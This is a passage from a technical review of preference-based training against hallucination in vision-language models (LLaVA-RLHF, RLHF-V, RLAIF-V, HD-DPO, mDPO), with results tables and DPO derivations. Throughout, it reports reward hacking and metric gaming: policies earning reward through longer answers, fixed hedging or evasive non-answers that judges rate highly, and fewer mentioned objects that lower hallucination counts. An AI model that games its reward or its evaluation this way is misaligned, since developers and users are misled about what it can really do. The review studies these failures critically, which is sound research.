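| Improved | Plain RLHF | 13B | 1.8 | 82.7 | 93.4 |
| Improved | Fact-RLHF | 13B | 2.1 | 81.5 | 94.1 |

The score rose from 1.3 to 2.1, a gain of 0.8 points, or 62%. The improved instruction data accounts for 0.5 points and Fact-RLHF for the other 0.3. Plain RLHF on top of the improved data added nothing. A larger reward model raised LLaVA-Bench scores substantially but did not improve MMHal-Bench scores, which is consistent with the policy gaining reward by writing longer answers.

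Fact-RLHF combines captions, known answers and the length penalty, and the paper does not test them separately. The last 0.3 points may therefore come from the reward model's access to facts, from shorter answers, or both.

A more detailed table in the paper's appendix gives the original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA a score of 1.55 instead of 1.3. The higher figure is probably right, because the model's scores for the eight question types average 1.55. The table also reports how many answers contained a hallucination, shown here as a number out of 96.

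| Model | Average rating | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7B | 1.55 | 73 |
| LLaVA-SFT+, 7B | 1.76 | 64 |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 7B | 2.05 | 65 |
| LLaVA, 13B | 1.11 | 81 |
| LLaVA-SFT+, 13B | 2.43 | 53 |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 13B | 2.53 | 55 |

By these figures, the 7-billion-parameter model's rating rose by 32%, not 60%, with feedback contributing 0.29 points and the data 0.21. But only the data reduced the number of answers with hallucinations. After feedback, the smaller model gave one more such answer and the larger model two more. Since the scale always places answers without hallucinations above those with them, the ratings can have risen only because GPT-4 found the answers more informative.

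This count has the same weakness as CHAIR_s. If LLaVA-RLHF's answers were longer, the same number of answers with hallucinations could mean fewer errors per claim. With only 96 questions, a change of 0.3 in the average could also be partly due to chance.

The comparison with other models is less impressive than the abstract suggests. With 7 billion parameters, InstructBLIP scored 2.10, slightly more than LLaVA-RLHF at that size. With 13 billion, InstructBLIP scored 2.14 and LLaVA-RLHF scored 18% higher.

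The POPE score fell from 82.7 to 81.5 because LLaVA-RLHF answered "yes" less often than LLaVA-SFT+, to 42% of the questions rather than 47%. On the adversarial questions, the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers imply that false confirmations of absent objects fell from 19% to 13%, while misses of present objects rose from 20% to 25%. Training on referring expressions had a similar effect on Geigle and colleagues' models. LLaVA-RLHF became more cautious, which is useful if an invented object does more harm than an overlooked one, but it did not get better at telling present objects from absent ones.

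### Filtering the data with the reward model

In preliminary tests, Sun and colleagues tried a simpler use of the Fact-RLHF reward model: filtering bad answers out of LLaVA's instruction data. They removed 70%, 50% or 30% of the data and trained a new LLaVA on the rest. LLaVA-Bench scores were 81.2, 81.5 and 81.8 respectively, compared with 81.0 for the full data, and the results on MMHal-Bench and POPE hardly changed.

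They suggested that either filtered data, like all instruction data, gives the model no negative feedback, or the reward model was not good enough to find the bad data. The test cannot show which explanation is right. If the reward model was at fault, that is also a problem for the reinforcement learning, which used the same reward model.

### The Houston airport and the missing rider

The paper opens with two examples meant to show what feedback achieved. In the first, the question is where a photograph was taken. The reference answer is an airport in Houston, inferred from the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas". LLaVA answered that it was an airport, and LLaVA-SFT+ that it was the Houston airport. LLaVA-RLHF answered that it was the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and added that the large sign gave the airport's name.

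Sun's team presented this as the more helpful answer. But Houston has a second large airport, Hobby, and the slogan names only the city. Unless the sign contained more than the reference answer mentions, the airport in LLaVA-RLHF's answer is a guess, and the evidence given for it is made up. The guess may well be correct, since Intercontinental is the larger airport, but the image does not support it, and it sounds more convincing than the vaguer answers it replaced.

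The second example is a question about the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the motorcycle in the image has no rider. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and LLaVA-SFT+ answered that it was a man. LLaVA-RLHF replied that the image showed only a parked motorcycle and did not provide enough information, then added that the rider could be of any gender and that one should avoid assumptions. This is better than inventing a rider, but the reply never plainly states that there isn't one.

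### Evasive answers score well

Sun and colleagues warned that short or evasive answers can get high scores on MMHal-Bench, and recommended using it together with LLaVA-Bench. The problem comes from the rating scale, which gives a 3 to an answer that is uninformative but free of hallucination. A model that answered "I can't tell" to every question would therefore average 3.0, higher than the 2.53 of the best LLaVA-RLHF model.

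The prompt for the GPT-4 judge includes such a case as an example, an answer to the Houston question that identifies an airport but states that its location cannot be determined. According to the prompt, this is not a hallucination, and failing to answer is acceptable.

One of the paper's experiments probably shows the effect. When Sun's team added only the yes/no questions from VQAv2 to LLaVA's data, without any feedback, the MMHal-Bench score rose from 1.3 to 2.0, one of the best in the study and nearly as high as with Fact-RLHF. But the LLaVA-Bench score fell from 81.0 to 30.4, most likely because the model had learned to answer in a word or two.

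Newer judges still have this weakness. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, took one model's answers to the 96 questions and changed only their style. "There is" became "there appears to be", and some answers began with a phrase about the visual information in the image. The ratings from Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 rose by 0.17 to 0.20 points. That is more than half the gain from feedback in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-RLHF, although different judges rated that model.

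Hedging can be honest when a model is unsure, and the instructions to Sun's crowdworkers asked for it. But these hedges followed fixed rules, regardless of how sure the model was. Liang and colleagues also found that in pairs labelled by AI judges, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedging phrases as the rejected ones. A model trained on those pairs with DPO hedged 2.3 times as often as before.

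### What later reward models changed

A reward model can reproduce human preferences surprisingly well without the image. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three preference datasets, once with the images and once without. On new pairs from the largest dataset, the models picked the preferred answer 87.1% of the time with images and 85.4% without. Length was part of the reason, since the preferred answer was the longer one in 60% of the pairs in that dataset and 68% in another. But the text-only models remained accurate when long and short answers were preferred equally often, so they had also learned other cues in the wording.

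Such clues stop working when the answers come from a different dataset. The normal models' average accuracy dropped from 91.4% on pairs from the dataset they had trained on to 68.1% on pairs from the other two. Zichao Li and colleagues therefore trained a text-only reward model alongside the normal one and gave more weight to the pairs it got wrong, since judging those requires the image. This raised accuracy on unfamiliar data to 78.5%. LLaVA-RLHF's reward model may also have relied on such clues, which would explain why captions helped it.

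In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected richer human feedback by having more than 50 annotators rank answers and explain their rankings, which produced 120,000 comparisons. Their reward model writes a critique of an answer, then uses it to score the answer. On their own test, the share of questions for which the model ranked all the answers correctly was 17 percentage points higher with this critique step. With human-written critiques, the share reached about 90%, so critique quality was the main limit.

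They then used the comparisons and the reward model to train LLaVA-OneVision, a much stronger successor to LLaVA, with a version of DPO. As with LLaVA-RLHF, the judge's average rating on MMHal-Bench rose, from 3.22 to 4.08, but the share of answers with a hallucination did not fall, staying at 38.54% (37 of 96). Free descriptions improved slightly, with CHAIR_s falling from 44.0% to 41.7%.

The critique-writing reward model from *MM-RLHF* also did poorly on an outside test, *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024). The test has 1,250 pairs of answers, most of them chosen because small models consistently preferred the wrong one. AI judges failed more often on whether an object was present than on reasoning. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports that the *MM-RLHF* model was right on 50.5% of the hallucination pairs, about the same as guessing. GPT-4o reached 67.6%, and a newer specialised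 model, Skywork-VL-Reward, reached 79.8%.

In *ARM-Thinker*, Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) developed a reward model that can crop and enlarge parts of the image before choosing between two answers. They report an average improvement of 16.2% on reward-model benchmarks. Inspecting the image this way addresses the original difficulty more directly than captions do, because it also works for images that nobody has described.

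Larger reward models alone have not solved reward hacking. One experiment in *Perception-R1* (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model to reward accurate perception. The reward rose quickly and levelled off after about 100 steps, but from then on the policy answered fewer questions correctly than one trained with the paper's standard reward model.

The most recent approach uses no human preferences. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of comparison loss as LLaVA-RLHF but created the worse answer by changing one fact in a real caption, such as turning a red fence blue. Most of the pairs have exactly the same length, so the reward model should have nothing to learn from length. Even so, two versions of it came to favour opposite lengths. On one length-sensitive group of test questions, the version built on a 2-billion-parameter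 model was right 99.8% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter version 19%.

Yueying Li and colleagues then trained the reward model on answers from the model they wanted to improve instead of on edited captions. A program checked these answers, and each training pair contained a correct answer and a wrong one to the same prompt. When the new reward model picked the best of 16 captions, the share that mentioned an absent object was 5.1 percentage points lower than in the captioning model's ordinary output. Earlier versions trained on edited captions had produced no such improvement, although they scored higher on VL-RewardBench. The program used CHAIR both to label the training captions and to measure the result, so the result shows a gain only for objects that CHAIR can count.

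## RLHF-V and RLAIF-V: feedback on single claims

A detailed image description can contain a dozen claims. If one description misreads a clock and another invents a chair, an annotator asked to pick the better one may find neither clearly better. The annotator's preference also doesn't identify the false claims. LLaVA-RLHF was trained on preferences between whole descriptions, while RLHF-V and its successor RLAIF-V collect feedback on individual claims.

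### Correcting only the wrong words

In RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues argued that a ranking of whole answers mixes together several kinds of difference between the preferred answer and the rejected one. Some are differences people care about, such as whether a claim is true. Others are surface habits that happen to accompany the preferred answers, and a model can learn to imitate these instead. The rest is random variation in wording, which isn't misleading but makes the useful differences harder to learn.

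RLHF-V asked annotators to rewrite only the hallucinated passages in each answer. The original answer was then treated as the rejected one and the corrected version as the preferred one. The answers came from Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter vision-language model that some of the same researchers had built. The corrected answers averaged 64 words, with 2.65 corrected passages each.

A correction also supplies the right answer. If both descriptions misread a clock, choosing the better one doesn't teach the model the correct time.

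### Direct preference optimization

LLaVA-RLHF needed a reward model and then reinforcement learning. RLHF-V instead builds on DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced for text-only models. DPO starts from the same objective as LLaVA-RLHF, which is to maximize the reward r minus β times the divergence from the starting model π₀. The derivation has three steps. Every term depends on the image and prompt, which the notation here leaves out.

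1. For any reward, the policy that maximises the objective has a known form:

   π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

   Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over all possible answers, so computing it is impractical.

2. Solving this equation for the reward gives

   r(y) = β · log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)) + β · log Z

3. The loss for training a reward model contains only the difference between the rewards of the preferred answer y₁ and the rejected answer y₀. Both answers respond to the same image and prompt, so they have the same Z, which cancels:

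   L = −log σ(β · log(π(y₁) ÷ π₀(y₁)) − β · log(π(y₀) ÷ π₀(y₀)))

This loss contains only probabilities that the two models can compute directly. Training no longer needs a separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to generate new answers during training. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the adjustment is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order.

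### Giving the corrected words more weight

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so ordinary DPO gives every token the same weight. Yu and colleagues replaced this sum with a weighted average, which they called dense DPO:

log π(y) = (1 ÷ N) · (Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ · Σ log p(corrected tokens))

N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. Dividing by N keeps longer answers from getting larger scores. The researchers set γ to 5 and β to 0.5.

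Suppose the model writes "A brown dog lies on a red sofa" and the annotator changes "red" to "blue". If each word is one token, there are seven unchanged tokens and one corrected token, so N is 7 + 5 × 1, or 12. The corrected word has a weight of 5/12 and every other word a weight of 1/12.

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of "blue" by 1.2 compared with the starting model, lowered that of "red" by 1.2, and left the other words unchanged. The colour has a weight of 5/12, so the two scores differ by 5/12 × 2.4, or 1.0. Multiplying by β gives 0.5, so the predicted probability of the annotator's preference is σ(0.5), or 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. With γ = 1, the colour's weight would be 1/8, the probability 0.54 and the loss 0.62.

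The first six words cancel in either case because the same words precede them in both versions. "Sofa" doesn't cancel exactly, since it follows "blue" in one version and "red" in the other. In a 64-word answer, dozens of words can follow the first correction, and small shifts in their probabilities could add up to more than the shift in the corrected word's probability. Giving corrected words extra weight reduces the influence of these later words.

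### What 1,400 corrections achieved

The reported 34.8% reduction comes from a test that Yu and colleagues call MHumanEval. People checked 146 answers from each model, 50 to prompts from Object HalBench and 96 to questions from MMHal-Bench. The share of answers with a hallucinated object fell from 33.6% (49 answers) for Muffin to 21.9% (32 answers) for RLHF-V. The share with any type of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of 26%.

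The table shows the percentage of answers with a hallucination.

| Model | Object HalBench | MHumanEval, objects | MHumanEval, all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 50.5 | 33.6 | 74.7 |
| Muffin, trained further on VQAv2 only | – | 34.3 | 65.1 |
| RLHF-V with ordinary DPO | – | 21.9 | 57.5 |
| RLHF-V | 12.2 | 21.9 | 55.5 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 38.1 | 37.7 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4V | 13.6 | 22.6 | 45.9 |

RLHF-V did much better than LLaVA-RLHF with about a seventh as many annotated samples, but the comparison isn't controlled because the two systems have different image encoders, language models and training algorithms. Even without feedback, Muffin had fewer object hallucinations on MHumanEval than LLaVA-RLHF.

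A second experiment is fairer. Yu's team trained the same base model, Muffin, on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's comparisons instead of their own corrections. Training on just 200 corrected answers was enough to match the resulting hallucination rate. However, LLaVA-RLHF's annotators had judged another model's answers, while the corrections addressed Muffin's own mistakes. This difference could matter a great deal, because when the researchers trained LLaVA on their corrections, the number of hallucinations fell by 13.8% and the share of answers containing one by just 5.9%, both in relative terms.

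The ablations also show that the corrections account for less of the improvement than the headline result suggests. RLHF-V includes further training on VQAv2's human-written answers, and this step alone lowered the overall hallucination rate from 74.7% to 65.1%, half of the total improvement. It did not reduce object hallucinations, so RLHF-V's improvement on those does seem to come from the feedback. Compared with ordinary DPO, dense weighting left only three more of 146 answers free of hallucinations, and it made errors about numbers slightly more common.

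Yu and colleagues also tested whether RLHF-V was less likely to name objects just because they usually appear in a scene. They compared how often models hallucinated ten common objects in general and in scenes where those objects are typical, such as a kitchen or a street. The average rate was 9.2 percentage points higher in the typical scenes for LLaVA-1.5 but only 1.7 points higher for RLHF-V. However, RLHF-V hallucinated these objects much less often in both settings, and the relative increase in the average rate was a little over 40% for both models. The feedback seems to have made hallucinations rarer in general without making the model less dependent on the type of scene.

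RLHF-V's descriptions were also fairly sparse. GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per answer, so its similar hallucination rate on Object HalBench is more impressive. On LLaVA-Bench, RLHF-V scored lower than Muffin for detailed description (75.3 compared with 79.7) but higher for conversation. The paper doesn't report coverage, so the size of any loss in coverage is unknown.

When the model was trained on 1,200 long GPT-4V descriptions to make its answers more detailed, it mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of its answers containing a hallucinated object rose from 21.9% to 45.2%. This fits Zhai and colleagues' view that a model learns to guess when its training answers contain details it cannot perceive.

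### RLAIF-V: an open model in place of the annotators

If corrections work best on the model whose mistakes they address, every new model needs its own annotators. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, replaced them with an open vision-language model. The method turns each prompt into training pairs in five steps:

1. The model in training writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A small language model splits each answer into separate claims and leaves out opinions.
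3. It turns each claim into a question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
4. A second vision-language model, the labeller, looks at the image and gives the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If "no" is more likely, the claim counts as rejected.
5. The score of an answer is minus the number of rejected claims. In each pair, the answer with the higher score is the preferred one.

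The researchers keep at most two pairs per prompt. They also drop pairs in which the preferred answer is too short, so that preferred and rejected answers differ in average length by less than a word.

Splitting the answers into claims made a large difference. In an experiment with LLaVA-1.5, people agreed with 96.7% of the preferences based on claim scores, but only 66.7% when the same labeller gave each answer one overall score. Training on the claim-based scores lowered the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 54.5% to 20.6%, while training on the overall scores lowered it only to 53.1%. An equal amount of data with whole-answer ratings from GPT-4V lowered it to 37.9%. The agreement figures would fit a sample of only 30 pairs, and ties counted as agreement, but the training results also favour splitting.

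### Keeping style out of the comparison

If a person wrote the preferred answer and a model wrote the rejected one, the model being trained can lower its loss by imitating the person's style. RLAIF-V avoids this by generating all candidates from the same model and prompt, changing only the random seed. The answers then sound alike and differ mainly in what they claim.

Yu and colleagues tested this on the prompts from the RLHF-V dataset. When they trained LLaVA-1.5 on pairs of its own answers, its response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 10.1%. When they replaced the preferred answers with human-corrected ones, the rate was 25.7%, even though the corrected answers were more accurate. With the original RLHF-V pairs, it was 28.5%.

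They attributed the worse result with human-corrected answers to style, but another reason may be that the corrections addressed other models' mistakes. Muffin generated 38.7% of the answers in the released RLHF-V dataset and the original LLaVA 28.8%, while LLaVA-1.5 generated none. Muffin's and LLaVA-1.5's scores across MMHal-Bench question types were almost uncorrelated (−0.09), which suggests that the two models fail on different questions. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

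RLAIF-V repeats the whole procedure because, after one round of training, the model makes fewer of its old mistakes and the old pairs no longer represent what it writes. The researchers ran four rounds of 4,000 prompts each, starting every round with new answers from the latest version of the model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, data collection took 48 hours on eight high-end graphics cards, and training took six hours.

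### Results with a stronger labeller and with none

The main experiment trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and used the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT as the labeller. In a second experiment, the 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM labelled its own answers. The table again shows the percentage of answers with a hallucination.

| Model | Labeller | Object HalBench | MHumanEval, all types |
|---|---|---|---|
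| LLaVA-1.5 7B | – | 54.5 | 67.1 |
| RLAIF-V 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 10.5 | 44.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | – | 12.6 | 53.4 |
| OmniLMM 12B | – | 19.4 | 52.7 |
| RLAIF-V 12B | OmniLMM itself | 4.5 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4V | – | 13.6 | 45.9 |

The drop from 54.5% to 10.5% is the 80.7% reduction in object hallucination that the paper reports. Human evaluators found a smaller improvement, with the number of answers containing any hallucination falling by 33.7%, from 98 to 65 out of 146. They also counted errors about numbers, positions and other details, which Object HalBench does not measure.

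On MMHal-Bench, the share of answers containing a hallucination fell from 63.5% to 32.3%, whereas LLaVA-RLHF's feedback stage had raised the average rating without reducing that share.

The trained model can also choose among its own answers. According to the DPO derivation, the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before indicates its reward. Yu and colleagues generated 32 answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward per token. This lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's hallucination rate to 6.8% on Object HalBench and 39.7% on MHumanEval, but required generating 32 times as many answers. Averaging over tokens was important. In a similar test, choosing by total reward favoured answers 7.7 words shorter than usual, while choosing by the average favoured answers 3.9 words longer.

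### What the descriptions lost

The RLAIF-V paper presents the gains as having no downside, because the model also improved slightly on MMStar, a test of general ability. MMStar uses multiple-choice questions, so it can't show whether the model's descriptions became less complete.

Lee (2026) measured this in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* on the released 7-billion-parameter model, using 500 COCO images and all 1,004 AMBER images. "Different objects" in the table is the average number of COCO categories a description names, whether or not they are in the image.

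| | LLaVA-1.5 | RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_i on COCO | 14.4% | 3.4% |
| Coverage on COCO | 80.5% | 68.4% |
| Words per description on COCO | 89.7 | 93.4 |
| Different objects on COCO | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| AMBER CHAIR | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| AMBER coverage | 51.8% | 50.0% |

RLAIF-V wrote slightly more but named one fewer object. Lee also measured hallucination by counting each kind of object only once per description, and the share of invented objects fell from 26.4% to 7.4%. By these figures, RLAIF-V dropped about two invented objects for each real one. This is a much better trade-off than in Geigle and colleagues' captions with boxes, which lost about four real objects for each invented one. On AMBER, which has a wider object list, RLAIF-V lost little coverage.

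To measure how much of the improvement came from saying less, Lee made the original LLaVA-1.5 stop earlier by adding a constant to the score of the token that ends an answer. Lee adjusted the constant until coverage matched RLAIF-V's. This alone reproduced 61% of the drop in CHAIR_i on COCO and 20% on AMBER. At equal coverage, RLAIF-V's CHAIR_i on COCO was still 4.3 points lower (95% interval 2.6 to 6.1). RLAIF-V therefore does more than shorten the list of objects, but listing fewer objects explains a large part of its improvement on COCO.

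Lee's reverse test, which made RLAIF-V write longer descriptions, was less successful. It recovered only 2% of the lost coverage on COCO, and almost all the added mentions repeated objects already mentioned. RLAIF-V was also 3.4 to 5.6 points less accurate than LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, because it answered "yes" less often.

One likely cause is the scoring rule, under which the answer with fewer rejected claims wins. If the labeller rejects one of four claims in one answer and two of ten in another, the first answer wins, even though a larger share of its claims is wrong. An answer with no checkable claims would get the best possible score. Matching answers by word count doesn't prevent this, because a model can fill the space with more remarks about the same few objects, which is roughly what Lee found.

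Yu and colleagues also tried scoring answers by the share of rejected claims instead of the count. People agreed with 83.3% of the resulting preferences, compared with 96.7% for the count. The model trained using the share hallucinated in 27.1% of its Object HalBench responses, compared with 13.3% for the one trained using the count. The researchers didn't measure coverage for either rule, so part of the count's advantage may come from rewarding answers that claim less.

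### Whether a labeller passes on its blind spots

If a labeller accepts a false claim, training won't discourage that claim and may even reinforce it. If the labeller rejects a true claim, perhaps because the object is small, the model learns to leave that object out.

A model trained on AI feedback can hallucinate less than the model that labelled its data. RLAIF-V 7B hallucinated less than its labeller, LLaVA-NeXT, and OmniLMM improved with only itself as labeller. This is possible because checking a claim is easier than writing a description. A separate question about a claim leaves out the preceding words that made a false detail likely, so the same model may answer "no".

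This only helps with errors that the labeller can recognise when asked, not with details its image encoder has lost. After four rounds as its own labeller, OmniLMM still hallucinated in 35.6% of its answers, according to the human judges. Labeller quality also mattered when another model did the checking. In the smaller experiment with LLaVA-1.5, replacing LLaVA-NeXT with OmniLMM as labeller raised the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 20.6% to 33.0%.

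Related models may share more errors than unrelated ones. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had twelve vision-language models score one another's one-sentence captions for 4,500 images. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how well each model's captions scored overall, the researchers found that all twelve models favoured their own captions. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured captions from other models in the LLaVA family. The researchers suspect that judges overrate text they would be likely to generate themselves.

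RLAIF-V's main experiment paired two LLaVA models, but a general preference for that family wouldn't favor either of two answers from the same model. The greater risk is that both models rate the same false claim as plausible. Koyama and colleagues tested scores for whole captions, not yes/no questions about single claims, so their study doesn't show how often this happens.

Liang and colleagues found that AI-labelled pairs favour hedged wording, even between answers of nearly equal length. Claim splitting should at least protect against this preference, because turning an answer into a list of plain questions removes most of the hedging.

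To test directly for the labeller's blind spots, researchers could collect false claims that the labeller accepts and check whether they become more common after training. The RLAIF-V experiments measured only overall error rates, which can fall even if some kinds of error increase.

### HD-DPO: weighting errors by severity

RLAIF-V's score weights all rejected claims equally, so a slightly wrong colour carries the same penalty as an invented person. *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposed HD-DPO, which gives more weight to severe errors.

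They first selected images on which the model was unstable, meaning that adding noise to the image made the model's description much less confident and a much worse match for the original. This left 5,000 of 23,000 images. GPT-4V then marked the errors in each description, explained them and wrote a corrected version. In manual checks, GPT-4V was right 93.5% of the time.

The severity of a sentence is the product of two numbers. The first depends on whether the model in training recognises its own error:

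- 0.5 if it recognises the error when asked
- 1 if it does so only after reading GPT-4V's explanation
- 1.5 if it still doesn't

The second factor is 1 for a sentence with one type of error, plus 0.5 for each further type, and the total is multiplied by 1.2 if one of the types is an object error. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence gets both the number and the position of some children wrong, and the model never recognises the mistake, so the severity is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A wrong car colour that the model recognises at once has a severity of 0.5. The score s of a whole answer is the average severity of its faulty sentences, weighted by their length.

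HD-DPO multiplies the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by s:

L = −log σ(β · log(π(y₁) ÷ π₀(y₁)) − s · β · log(π(y₀) ÷ π₀(y₀)))

A severe error thus lowers the probability of the rejected answer more. The original derivation doesn't justify this change, because Z cancels only if both answers have the same weight. The change may still help, but only experiments can show whether it does.

HD-DPO also multiplies the image features of the affected regions by the score s. The researchers describe this as directing more attention to those regions, but for a mild error with a score of 0.5, it makes the features smaller.

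Xu and colleagues added the parts of the method to LLaVA-1.5 one at a time. The last column gives the share of MMHal-Bench answers that contain a hallucination, and all values are percentages.

| Training | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 24.3 | 58 |
| Ordinary DPO, random images | 6.1 | 4.2 | 51 |
| Ordinary DPO, selected images | 5.6 | 4.1 | 49 |
| With severity in the loss | 4.5 | 3.0 | 44 |
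| Full HD-DPO | 4.1 | 2.8 | 41 |

CHAIR_s fell by 43 points, and ordinary DPO on random images accounts for 41 of them. Severity may matter more on MMHal-Bench, where the two weighting steps lowered the hallucination rate by eight points, but the benchmark has only 96 questions, so eight points is about eight answers.

Xu and colleagues also trained on 1,000 samples of one error type at a time. Training on counting errors alone lowered CHAIR_s from 47.3% to 40.7%, although CHAIR doesn't measure counting errors. The model may have become more careful in general or learned to mention less. The paper doesn't report coverage for any of its models, although one of its benchmarks, AMBER, includes a coverage score.

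*Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) compares ordinary DPO with HSA-DPO, an earlier method that also puts the severity weight on the rejected answer. Each method was used to train LLaVA-1.5 on the same 8,386 pairs. The response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 53.0% to 37.7% with ordinary DPO and to 38.0% with HSA-DPO. Coverage on AMBER fell from 51.7% to 49.9% and 50.0%, respectively. These are single runs, and HSA-DPO calculates severity differently, but the results give no sign that weighting the rejected answer by severity helps.

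## mDPO and its successors: preference training that depends on the image

Preference pairs can teach a model surface habits, such as writing longer or more cautious answers, regardless of what the images show. *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the images contribute by removing them.

### Training with the images removed

The mDPO paper compared two copies of Bunny, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, using 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a dataset built from the answers of 12 vision-language models. One copy went through ordinary DPO, and the other trained on the same questions and answers with every image deleted.

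The copy trained with images scored 2.28 on MMHal-Bench's scale from 0 to 6, and the copy trained without them scored about the same or slightly higher. Wang and colleagues concluded that a model trained with DPO can learn which wording people prefer while ignoring the image, which they called "unconditional preference". Zichao Li and colleagues found a similar result with their reward models, which picked the preferred answer almost as often without the images as with them.

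The result is less dramatic than it sounds, however, because DPO with images had improved Bunny's score by only 0.17 points, from 2.11, on a test of 96 questions. There was little gain to lose when the images were removed. The experiment also covers only one small model and one dataset. Silkie's answers come from many models, so they probably differ a lot in style, which a model can learn from the text alone. RLAIF-V's pairs differ mainly in their claims, so removing their images would be a harder test of the idea.

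### mDPO's two additions

mDPO keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds two terms. One compares the same answer under two images. I is the original image, I′ is a damaged copy, and y₁ is the preferred answer:

L_image = −log σ(β · log(π(y₁ | I) ÷ π₀(y₁ | I)) − β · log(π(y₁ | I′) ÷ π₀(y₁ | I′)))

As before, π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. Both sides have the same text, so the model can lower this loss only by responding to the difference between the images.

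For example, a model might score the answer "A brown dog lies on a blue sofa" with the full photograph and with a damaged copy that shows only a corner of the sofa. If training has only made the model more likely to produce this kind of sentence, the answer's log-probability might rise by 1 with both images. The difference between the two changes is then zero, and the loss stays at its starting value of 0.69. If the log-probability rises by 1 with the full photograph and falls by 1 with the damaged one, the difference is 2 and, with β = 0.1, the loss drops to 0.60.

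The damaged image is a random crop, whose size the paper gives as less than 20% of the original. This figure apparently refers to the part that remains, since the paper describes such crops as containing "insufficient visual information".

The other addition, the anchor, deals with a side effect of DPO. The ordinary loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, so a model can lower it by making both answers less likely. If the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 2 and that of the rejected one by 6, the loss improves from 0.69 to 0.51, although the model has become less likely to write the good answer. The anchor penalises this:

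L_anchor = −log σ(β · log(π(y₁ | I) ÷ π₀(y₁ | I)) − δ)

With δ = 0, the value used in the main experiments, the anchor loss in this example rises from 0.69 to 0.80. The loss pushes the preferred answer's probability back up but doesn't guarantee that it will exceed its starting value. mDPO adds the three losses with equal weight.

### What mDPO achieved

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny and the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on the same 10,000 pairs with DPO and with mDPO. All columns except the rating are percentages, and the Object HalBench column gives the share of responses with a hallucinated object.

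| Model | MMHal-Bench rating | MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination | Object HalBench | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny | 2.11 | 58 | 43.0 | 9.8 | 75.6 |
| Bunny, DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 44.3 | 7.9 | 74.1 |
| Bunny, mDPO | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 | 4.9 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.19 | 57 | 54.7 | 7.4 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, DPO | 2.14 | 65 | 49.0 | 6.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, mDPO | 2.39 | 54 | 35.7 | 4.4 | 52.4 |

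Training on these pairs with ordinary DPO helped little and even made LLaVA-1.5 worse on MMHal-Bench. mDPO lowered every hallucination rate, but it also reduced Bunny's coverage by 8 points. The paper calls this loss minor, but it is more than five times the loss with DPO. LLaVA-1.5's coverage was slightly higher after mDPO than before, so its descriptions did not improve by naming fewer real objects.

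Human experts also compared the two versions of Bunny on MMHal-Bench. They preferred DPO's answer in 11% of cases and rated mDPO's as equal or better in the rest.

Both additions seem necessary. The image comparison alone raised Bunny's MMHal-Bench rating from DPO's 2.28 to 2.50, the anchor alone raised it to 2.36, and the two together raised it to 2.96. On Object HalBench, the hallucination rate fell from DPO's 44.3% to 34.3% with the image comparison, 40.3% with the anchor, and 27.0% with both.

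The gains on MMHal-Bench were uneven. On its twelve questions about things not in the image, the average rating rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO, which accounts for about half of the overall difference between the two methods. Ratings for questions about attributes fell from 3.92 for the original Bunny to 3.25 with DPO and 3.08 with mDPO. The image comparison may therefore teach a model to notice when the image doesn't support the question more than to see details correctly.

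The choice of damaged image also affected the hallucination rate. Replacing the crop with a random image raised the Object HalBench rate from 27.0% to 40.7%. The researchers suggested that an unrelated picture is too easy to tell from the right one. With larger crops, between 20% and 50% of the image, the rate was 33.7%.

### The term that no longer cancels

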